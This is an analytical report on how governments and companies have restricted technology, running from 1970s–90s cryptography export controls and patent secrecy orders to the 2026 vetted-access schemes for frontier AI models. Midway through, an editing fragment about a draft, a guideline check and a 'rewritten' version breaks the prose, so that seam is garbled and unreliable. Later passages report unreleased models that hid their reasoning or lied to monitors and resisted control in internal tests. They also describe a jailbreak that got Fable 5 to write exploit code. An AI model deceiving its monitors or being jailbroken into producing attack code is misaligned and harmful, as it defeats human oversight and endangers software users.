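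The government could also restrict research through its funding. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund work that Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist, had asked the civilian National Science Foundation to support. Adleman refused because he feared the NSA would classify the results. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would continue to fund cryptography, but the foundation asked Adleman to hold back potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them.

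Reviewing proposals could also miss important research. The NSA had approved an earlier grant to Ronald Rivest of MIT, who used it to develop RSA, the cipher named after him, Adi Shamir and Adleman. RSA went on to protect much of the internet's traffic. According to the agency's history, the wording was so general that no one "spotted the threat". Proposals describe what researchers expect to find, but the discoveries that matter most to a security agency are often unexpected.

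### Weak keys for export

The government had much more success restricting products, mainly by limiting the length of the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. An attacker who finds no flaw in a cipher can still try every possible key, and each extra bit, or binary digit, doubles the number of keys. Going from 40 bits to 56 therefore makes the search 65,536 times as long. The table shows how long a full search would take at 90 billion keys a second, roughly the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built in 1998 for under $250,000. On average, an attacker finds the right key halfway through.

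| Key length | Time to try every key | Where this length appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 seconds | Mass-market software for export in the early 1990s |
| 48 bits | 52 minutes | The NSA's preference for the national standard in the 1970s |
| 56 bits | 9 days | The Data Encryption Standard of 1977 |
| 64 bits | 6.5 years | Proposed 1995 export limit for software with a spare key for the authorities |
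| 80 bits | About 430,000 years | The Clipper chip of 1993 |
| 128 bits | More than 10²⁰ years | Web browsers for sale inside the United States |

In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards proposed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher designed by IBM, for unclassified government work and recommended it to business. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, according to the National Research Council, but documents cited by Corrigan-Gibbs indicate that the NSA urged IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48 and that the two settled on 56. Some of the NSA's other suggestions strengthened the cipher against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about. In 1979 Inman said the charge that the agency had weakened the standard was "totally false". Decades later he said the aim had been protection that would defeat a company's competitors but not a country making a dedicated effort. Official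 denials were therefore poor evidence about this kind of control while it was happening.

No law limited the encryption Americans could buy or use at home. Every sale abroad needed a State Department licence, because the Munitions List covered "speech scramblers, privacy devices, cryptographic devices" alongside guns and missiles. The NSA advised on the applications. Hardly anyone minded in the 1970s, when licensed exports of cryptographic devices came to only $800,000 in fiscal 1978 and $1.8 million in fiscal 1979.

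By the early 1990s software companies sold the same programs all over the world, and the export rule was getting in their way. Officials agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. Many firms did not want the expense of two versions and sold the weaker one at home as well, so the rule reduced Americans' security even though it did not legally apply to domestic sales. In 1996 Lotus gave the export edition of its Notes software 64-bit keys but disclosed 24 of those bits to the NSA in a form only the agency could read. The NSA then had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to search for all 64.

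### Clipper, PGP and the courts, 1991–2000

The rules were far less effective against a programmer with nothing to sell. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, with 128-bit keys. Others put it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years for possibly breaching the arms regulations, then dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book. Printed books needed no export licence, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later edition and rebuilt the program from it.

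The Clinton administration responded to strong encryption by promoting a version that the government could decrypt. In 1992 AT&T had announced a telephone that encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard. On April 16, 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher. According to the National Research Council, the government was trying in part to prevent a mass market in telephones like AT&T's, because such a market would have obstructed lawful wiretaps. Each Clipper chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement known as key escrow. With every call, the chip sent a block of data that identified the chip and contained the call's encrypted key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key, and listen.

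AT&T put the Clipper chip in its telephone. Almost every written comment the government received opposed the plan, but the government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could send a false block of data and keep the strong encryption while shutting out the police. Few private customers bought the telephone.

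In November 1996 an executive order moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. This mattered because Commerce exists to promote trade, although the Justice Department also gained a say in licences. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover a key. At the end of 1998 the government stopped requiring that promise for 56-bit exports.

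The only serious move towards a domestic ban came from Congress. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee, with the FBI's support, approved a bill that would have banned the sale of encryption in the United States from 2000 unless it gave the authorities immediate access. Other committees approved versions with the opposite aim, and no version became law.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. The department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge in California held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, because it set no firm limits on officials and gave applicants no prompt hearing in court. An appeals court panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. That September the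 full court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but it never did because the government changed the rules first.

Under the rule of January 14, 2000, companies could export encryption of any key length to private buyers almost everywhere after a single technical review. They could also export retail products to foreign governments, though some sales to governments still needed a licence. Programmers could post source code publicly if they told the government where it was. Exports to embargoed countries remained banned.

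### The security agencies' case

The agencies had a reasonable case for restrictions, though they could present little of it in public. Inman argued in 1979 that the NSA would not intercept signals if it did not at least occasionally break a code. Publication could hurt that work because foreign governments might adopt ciphers the agency could not break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. American codes were also at risk if academics rediscovered the principles behind them. Wallerstein explains that the government still used some equipment from soon after the Second World War and was designing machines to last until 2030, so one published idea could shorten the life of systems that would take decades to replace. The FBI added its concern about wiretaps later, and *Regulating Contested Reality* finds no sign of it in the debates of the early 1980s.

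Hellman replied at the time that computers were spreading through business and that poor commercial encryption was a threat to national security. Inman later came to agree. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted the new ciphers more slowly than he had feared, so the damage was smaller than the NSA had projected. Export control may be one reason adoption was slow, in which case the policy worked for a while. Inman also said that if he had to decide again, he would ask how soon strong encryption could protect private companies, and he cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter.

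### Why the government gave way

Foreign supply, which industry often gave as the reason for the government's retreat, explains the timing poorly, because strong ciphers had been available abroad for years while the government kept its rules in place. The foreign supply does show that the rules were reducing American firms' sales and gaining less and less intelligence in return. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in June 1999, and a foreign buyer who could not get a strong American product could choose one of those.

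Commercial demand fits the timing better. Online shopping and banking grew quickly in the late 1990s and needed strong encryption both in the US and abroad. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, which is sympathetic to the campaign, describes a coalition of companies, privacy groups and technical experts from across the political spectrum. By 1999 more than half the members of the House had cosponsored a bill that would have freed most exports. The administration announced its new policy that September, before the House could vote.

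The free-speech rulings probably mattered less than their fame suggests. The *Bernstein* decision dealt with source code that people write for others to read, not the finished products that companies wanted to sell. Another federal court had ruled for the government in a similar case in 1996, and the appeal decision in Bernstein's favour was no longer in force when the new rule came out. The litigation does help explain why the rule treated published source code generously.

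The controls were only partly enforceable. Officials could not stop PGP, and a rule that allowed the export of a program on paper but not on a disk was hard to defend. But Netscape, Lotus and AT&T all obeyed, as large companies with export business and government customers usually do. The nuclear cases followed the same pattern.

*NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) records that the NSA itself also came to support looser export rules in the late 1990s, when the part of the agency that defends communications was taking more interest in private networks. It is hard to tell how much this support helped bring about the change in the rules, since the NSA may have backed a change it already expected.

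On balance, commercial demand seems to have determined when the government gave way, and the availability of foreign products meant that it lost less by doing so. If so, a forecaster should give more weight to the sales that a restriction puts at risk than to the strength of the legal case against it.

### Weaker products, but still on sale

Between 1975 and 2000 the government never took a strong encryption product off the American market for good. It came closest when it delayed Nicolai's scrambler for six months. In every one of those years, it would have been right to forecast that the government would influence what companies sold, but wrong to forecast that ordinary Americans would lose the right to buy the best commercial encryption. Customers abroad mostly could not buy the strongest American products until 2000, and were sold weaker versions under the same names.

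For AI, this suggests watching for differences between public and restricted versions of a model, as well as for models withheld entirely. A company might sell the public a model with certain abilities removed and give the full version to approved customers. Checking only whether the model is on sale would miss this. The difference would also be harder to detect than in the 1990s, when anyone could look up whether a browser used 40-bit or 128-bit encryption. An ability missing from an AI model shows up only when someone tests for it, and the approved customers, who could best compare the two versions, may have agreed not to talk.

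Weakened products can also stay in use after the policy behind them ends. In 2015, fifteen years after the rule changed, researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, and that an attacker could make modern browsers use them.

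## Secrecy orders on private patents: a base rate that can be counted

Nuclear research and cryptography are only two cases, too few for a base rate, but patent law provides thousands. The US Patent Office screens every application for national-security risks, orders some inventors to keep their inventions secret, and reports the totals each year. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has long collected these totals.

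### How a secrecy order works

Congress introduced the power as a wartime measure near the end of the First World War and revived it in July 1940. By 1951 the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, explains that peace would automatically have made the secret applications public. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 prevented this by extending the wartime rules into peacetime.

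A patent application has to describe an invention well enough for someone skilled in the field to build it, so publication can help a foreign army as well as a competitor. A small group of examiners screens applications for this risk as a side duty. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), which summarizes a court motion by the examiners' union, reports that 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners do this work and spend little more than two minutes on each application. They use a list of sensitive subjects. The 1971 edition, the latest the public can read, includes chemical warfare agents along with solar generators and inflatable boats. The government released later editions with almost everything blacked out, so inventors cannot check whether their subject is on the list.

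The Patent Office refers sensitive applications to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and any other agency the President has designated. At the Defense Department, the Defense Technology Security Administration circulates them to the armed services and sends back the department's recommendations, according to its *Patent Security Reviews*. If any reviewing agency asks for a secrecy order, the Patent Office must issue one. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, an agency must conclude that publishing a private invention "would" harm national security, whereas "might" is enough if the government has a property interest in the invention.

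Once a secrecy order is issued, the inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention must keep it secret, and the Patent Office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. The mildest orders forbid exports but allow disclosure for legitimate business purposes. The strictest require the application to be treated as classified and stored securely, and forbid all disclosure. The penalties for breaking an order are loss of the patent rights, up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) traces these penalties to a 1941 law.

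An order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely if it finds each time that the national interest still requires secrecy. An order in force during a war continues until a year after the fighting stops, and one in force during a national emergency continues until six months after the emergency ends. The inventor may petition against the order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but Nestor thinks this is unlikely to succeed because the inventor may not know why the agency objected.

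Inventors can also claim compensation, but only from the date when the Patent Office would otherwise have been ready to grant the patent. The agency that asked for the order decides the claim. If the two sides cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair. The House Government Operations Committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". In one case that did end in payment, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 in December 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

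### The Patent Office's figures

The table gives totals from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The last column counts what the Patent Office calls "John Doe" orders, which cover private inventors' work in which the government has no property interest.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
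| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The only figures for fiscal 2025 come from a speaker in *Your patent sucks*, a video about patents, who says 6,543 secrecy orders were in force and 18 new John Doe orders were issued.

To turn new orders into a rate, one needs the number of applications. Squires (2026), testifying as head of the Patent Office, gave 475,233 new applications for fiscal 2025, 2% more than the year before. The sums are:

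- Applications in fiscal 2024: 475,233 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 466,000
- New orders as a share of applications, 2024: 356 ÷ 466,000 ≈ 0.076%, or one in 1,300
- John Doe orders as a share of applications, 2025: 18 ÷ 475,233 ≈ 0.004%, or one in 26,000

The rate for 2024 is unusually high. Gross counts 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. But the recent rise does not show that the state is restricting more private work. The Navy and the Air Force asked for 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, and none of the 356 was a John Doe order. The number of John Doe orders also varies so much (29, then 1, then 25, then 0) that an average is safer than any one year. The average over the five years is about 15. The Federation of American Scientists recorded 39 in 2017 and 43 in 2018.

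NWSEO and POPA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), from the unions of weather service employees and patent examiners, states that only about 50 of 600,000 applications a year end in a secrecy order. That is close to the 2020 figure but far below the one for 2024. The unions had a reason to prefer a low number, because they were suing to regain bargaining rights that President Trump had ended on the ground that their members do national-security work.

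### The wartime programme, 1940–1945

During the Second World War, the Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications and 200 times the rate of 2005–2015. Examiners referred any application that seemed to concern national defence to staff from four agencies. A recommendation from any one agency was enough to impose an order, and inventors could not appeal.

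Gross used this programme to study how secrecy affects invention. In agency records he identified 8,475 of the secret applications, and about 19,000 others that officials had reviewed and decided not to restrict. His design works because most of the orders lapsed together in late 1945, so an application from 1940 could spend five years in secrecy and one from 1945 only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with open ones from the same technical class and filing year, then checked whether the difference depended on how early in the war the inventor had filed. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret longer.

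Among companies without war research contracts, longer secrecy meant less follow-on invention. Their secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for less time than those from 1940, were nearly 15% more likely to be cited in a later patent, after adjusting for age. The gap appeared in patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work rather than prevented it. Gross found no such effect for companies with war research contracts, which could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers.

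The evidence on commercial use comes from one company. Gross took 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and looked for them in five Du Pont product catalogues published between 1938 and 1956. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in a typical catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. This is the closest parallel in the patent record to taking an AI model off the market, although other products may have done the same job.

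Companies that received many orders also became less likely to patent in the affected fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest among small companies and those without a government customer. Frontier AI companies are large, and several sell to the government, so they resemble the companies that secrecy affected least. The orders did protect the technology, since new terms from the secret patents began to spread through books and other patents only in 1945, when the orders were ending.

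The government lifted most of the orders quickly. On August 30, 1945, days before Japan's formal surrender, officials agreed to cancel every order after 90 days unless an agency asked to keep it. The cancellation took effect on November 30. By the end of the year, about 93% of the orders had been lifted. Fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy. Two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

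Agencies rarely lift secrecy orders in peacetime. In fiscal 2024 they lifted 40 of the 6,155 orders in force at the start of the year, or 0.65%. The end of World War II forced officials to decide about every order at once, but in peacetime an official has to decide that a particular invention is now safe to publish, and has little to gain by doing so. One official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in place. Forecasters therefore need separate estimates of how likely a restriction is to start and how long it will last.

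### Choosing a comparison set

The rate of one in 1,300 covers all patent applications, including those for kitchen tools and golf clubs. For AI, a more useful rate is how often inventions receive secrecy orders when agencies have already listed their subject as sensitive.

Bloomberg Government's *Two More Unions to Push District Court to Block Trump CBA Order* (2025) reports a declaration in the unions' lawsuit by Valencia Martin-Wallace, a Patent Office executive, that nearly 20% of applications are flagged for further screening. If the same share applied in 2024, examiners flagged about 93,000 applications, and the 356 secrecy orders equal 0.38% of that number, or one in 260. That is about five times the rate for all applications.

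A narrower base rate counts only the applications that the military reviews. Cliffipedia's *Invention Secrecy Act*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, cites a 1997 report that 5% to 10% of these became secret. This figure is old and second-hand. It fits the newer figures only if most flagged applications never reach the military, because at those rates 356 orders would imply 3,560 to 7,120 reviews, less than 2% of all applications.

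| Comparison set | Share that received a secrecy order |
|---|---|
| All applications, counting only John Doe orders, 2025 | 0.004% |
| All applications, 2005–2015 | 0.02% |
| All applications, 2024 | 0.08% |
| Applications flagged for further screening, 2024 | 0.4% |
| All patents filed, Second World War | 4% |
| Applications under military review, 1997 | 5–10% |
| Applications under formal secrecy review, 1941–1945 | 25–40% |
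| Cryptography patents, 1939–1945 | 45% |

The highest figure is about 12,000 times the lowest, though every row is a fair reading of some record. The cryptography row needs the most caution. It comes from Gross's list of the ten technical classes with the highest secrecy rates, which also includes nuclear reactions (75%), radar (38%) and synthetic resins and rubbers (29%). Classes are on that list because the state restricted them so often, so any class taken from it is bound to show a high rate. A fair test would choose classes using only what an observer could have known beforehand. In 1939 an observer might well have named cryptography and radar as sensitive, but probably not synthetic rubber.

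### From patents to AI models

Frontier models are few and expensive, and the government already watches them closely, so the rates for all patent applications are a poor guide. Suppose that American companies release ten such models a year (an invented figure). At the 2024 rate for all applications, the government would stop one model every 130 years. At the rate for flagged applications, it would stop one every 26 years, and at the 1997 rate for military review, one every year or two. The export order of June 2026 made two models unavailable at once, which would be very unlikely if the 2024 rate for all applications were right.

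The number of secrecy orders also does not measure how often the government restricts AI. A company has little reason to apply for a patent on a frontier model, because it would have to explain how to build something it can already keep secret. Officials could put heavy pressure on every AI laboratory without issuing any secrecy orders. An order may also come too late for a method that a company does patent. Nestor points out that inventors can publish first and still file within a year, and that a 2013 change in patent law widened this exception.

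A secrecy order does not necessarily stop sales. Of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, 355 were of the mildest kind, which restricts exports. A similar restriction on AI might not affect American customers, provided the seller could distinguish them from foreign ones.

Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for. Private inventors without such ties have been much less likely to receive one, and the two orders imposed on cryptographers' inventions in 1978 were lifted that same year.

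Patent applications under military review are the closest comparison to frontier models, because officials have already singled out both for examination. The 5% to 10% rate of secrecy orders among these applications is probably too high an estimate for the withdrawal of a private model, since it includes government-funded inventions and orders that affect only exports. It may be too low in a war or a declared emergency. A forecaster who chooses this group because it fits the events of June 2026 would count those events twice by also using them to update the estimate.

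## Companies that hold back their own models: Project Glasswing and vetted access

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to chosen organizations because

That draft was about to add a reason the original doesn't state, so here is the corrected version.

<guideline_check>
The rewrite keeps all dates, names and comparisons, adds no causal claim, and stays one paragraph in a neutral report register.
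</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
In April 2026 Anthropic let only chosen organizations use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. No government had ordered the restriction. By November OpenAI and Google had also launched models for chosen customers only. In 2026 companies kept more models off general sale by choice than officials did by order.

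### Project Glasswing

The founding statement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners: the technology companies Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

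Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, some in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also expected similar abilities to spread to less careful developers before long, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. It did not plan to sell Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to sell models of that class once it could block their most dangerous output. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card, the technical report that accompanies a release, for a model it was not selling.

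On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. CyberScoop reported that the company would not release models of this class to the public, but Anthropic released one a week later.

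### One model in two versions

On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In its launch post Anthropic explains how the public version works:

1. A customer sends a request to Fable 5.
2. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, look for signs of hacking, of risky biology or chemistry, or of distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.
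3. If the classifiers find nothing, Fable 5 answers, about as well as Mythos 5 would.
4. If they find something, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the customer gets a notice.

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never reached the fourth step. The classifiers also block many harmless requests by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, meaning that someone who slightly tricks the classifiers should still get only harmless work out of the model. The margin also restricts legitimate users. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model.

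Fable 5 resembles Netscape's export browser of the 1990s, except that Anthropic tells customers whenever they get the weaker service, so outsiders can work out which requests get it. On other requests, Fable and Mythos perform similarly. In the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November versions scored 74.6% (Fable) and 75.3% (Mythos) on a test of scientific research.

Access to Mythos then widened in steps. In August Anthropic began running Claude Security, a product that scans business customers' code for flaws, on Mythos 5, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. Since October 6 security workers have been able to apply for Mythos models themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

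- **Defense Access** is open to organizations and individuals, including volunteers who maintain open-source software. An individual needs a government photo ID and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. It allows up to 75 users.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application "in collaboration with the US government". Existing Glasswing members moved to this tier.

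### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had a similar system by June, when Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for vetted security researchers. In August the company divided its Daybreak security programme into Blue and Red tiers and added GPT-5.6-Cyber, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported. On November 5 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in Daybreak Red, with the rest of that tier to follow. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated the cyber risk of GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

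OpenAI tunes a separate security version of a general model, while Anthropic puts different filters on one model. The effect on ordinary customers is much the same, since both companies sell them the general abilities and withhold the hacking abilities.

Google briefly went further and withheld a whole general-purpose model. On October 28 it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model, and gave it only to selected cyber defenders. It planned to widen access through its Fairwind programme, which has more than 650 partners, including governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the conditions: a background check, use by internal security teams only, logging, and no sharing of access. Google gave no date for general sale, but began it on November 10. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge,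 2026) reports that developers, businesses and subscribers paying at least $100 a month could then use it.

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) points out that large companies can meet the conditions for identity-based vetting, but the maintainers of the open-source code they depend on often cannot. Those maintainers must still deal with the flaws that others find. Anthropic has partly addressed this objection by donating $4 million to open-source groups and opening its lowest tier to individual maintainers.

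### How long the restrictions lasted

General sale here means that any paying customer can use a model without approval. The table covers the period to December 5, 2026.

| Model | Announced | Who had access at first | Time until general sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | About 50 organizations | Never sold generally; Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, after 63 days |
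| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | Glasswing partners | Not on general sale; filtered version (Fable 5) the same day |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August | Approved Daybreak users | Not on general sale |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | Selected cyber defenders | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 5 | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Not on general sale after 30 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Vetted security and life-science organizations | Not on general sale; filtered version (Fable 5.2) the same day |

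General abilities reached the market within about two months, but the hacking abilities are still not on it, although far more people can now apply for them. Glasswing grew from about 50 organizations to about 200 in eight weeks, and four months later an individual with a passport could apply for a Mythos model.

The wording of a forecast question can decide how these cases count. Under a test of 60 days without public sales, Anthropic withdrew its best model in the spring of 2026, because 63 days passed before Fable 5 went on sale. If a filtered version does not count as the same model, the withdrawal has not ended. If only a government-ordered withdrawal counts, there was none in April.

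### Models that never leave the company

A company can also keep a model entirely to itself. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. Some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

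OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither company committed in its reply to withholding a model. The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could be a small share of the staff, so the report is stronger evidence that withholding models is being discussed than that either company will do it.

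These employees fear that a model itself might resist control, which would make it dangerous whoever used it, including its maker. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview under Glasswing because customers might misuse it, and checking customers reduces that risk. Neither customer checks nor filters like Fable 5's would make a model that resists control safe, so a restriction on these grounds could last much longer than 63 days. One compromise Mills describes is selling products built on a model, for instance in science or mathematics, without selling direct access to it. Claude Security already works somewhat like this.

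An internal-only policy would be withdrawal without state control. It would be hard to date because every developer has models it has not released yet, and a long wait looks the same as a permanent decision until much later. The best public clue is work that a company publishes with an unreleased model. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with a "research" version of Claude. The problem had been open for more than 150 years. Observers can measure how long it is until customers can buy a model that does comparable work.

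### Danger, scarcity, marketing or preparation for state control

Companies may restrict access to a model for several reasons, and they have an interest in citing danger whatever the real reason is. If the reason is danger, restrictions should follow the dangerous abilities and loosen once safeguards cover them. Anthropic's restrictions did both. Its filters cover hacking and biology and leave most other work alone, and it doubled the number of people building the cyber safeguards in the month before the launch of Fable 5. The security flaws that AI models find are also real. Mozilla gave a high severity rating to 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found in the Firefox browser, and began fixing them.

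The timing in June fits less well. Anthropic went from lacking adequate safeguards on June 2 to calling them "robust enough for a general release" on June 9. With so many staff already working on the problem, it probably knew on June 2 that a launch was close. A company's statement that it will not sell a model is therefore weak evidence about whether it will be selling that model even a week later.

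Scarce computing power may have been one reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April. It cost two and a half times as much to use as Mythos 5 did later, and even Fable 5 strained supply. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports a plan to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions after two weeks until capacity was sufficient. But scarcity cannot explain why Mythos 5 stayed closed while Fable 5 was open, because they are the same model and need about the same computing power. A company short of chips would raise prices or cap everyone's use, and would have no reason to ask for proof of identity or evidence of security work.

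Restricting access is also good publicity. Axios observed that selective access let both companies earn money from their strongest models while they considered stock-market listings, and that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to be let in. Anthropic announced the June expansion a day after it disclosed a confidential filing for a listing, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026). *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It* (Park, 2026) cites *Ars Technica*'s view that Carbon only slightly improved on a model Google had released to everyone two weeks earlier. If so, Google lost little by delaying Carbon's release.

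Prices help to test this motive. Anthropic charged the same for Fable and Mythos at both the June and November launches, so its vetted customers pay nothing extra for exclusivity. OpenAI charges $20 and $100 per million tokens for GPT-6 Cyber, which TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* describes as well above the prices of its general GPT-6 models. Higher running costs could explain the difference, but if OpenAI cut the price as soon as a rival offered an equal model, it would suggest OpenAI had been charging for exclusivity. On the evidence so far, misuse risk explains the split between Fable and Mythos better than marketing does, but marketing explains Carbon's 13 days about as well as danger does.

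The argument that these schemes are preparation for state control rests on the government's role in them. Anthropic planned to widen access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government", and officials take part in reviews for its top tier. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google put Carbon through the government's voluntary testing process before release. But Anthropic also admitted partners in more than 15 countries and lets individuals into its lowest tier with no government review. A company preparing to hand over control would have less reason to do either.

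Vetted access makes state control easier, even if the company never intended that. Anthropic already checks its customers' identities, limits the number of users in its upper tiers and by default keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days. An official who wanted to choose the customers could take over this system instead of building one. Officials already intervened in June with an export order that led Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The most informative sign of state control would be officials turning away a customer the company wanted to serve. A new requirement that users be American or hold a security clearance would also suggest state control, and outsiders could see it in the published terms.

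## The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from foreigners everywhere. That evening Anthropic switched them off for all its customers. The order was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers instead of the public. By July 9, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale.

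### The Amazon finding and the letter

Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind filters, so a jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards) matters more in Fable than in a weaker model. Amazon researchers found one. Anthropic later said that the researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and that in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose money from a ban.

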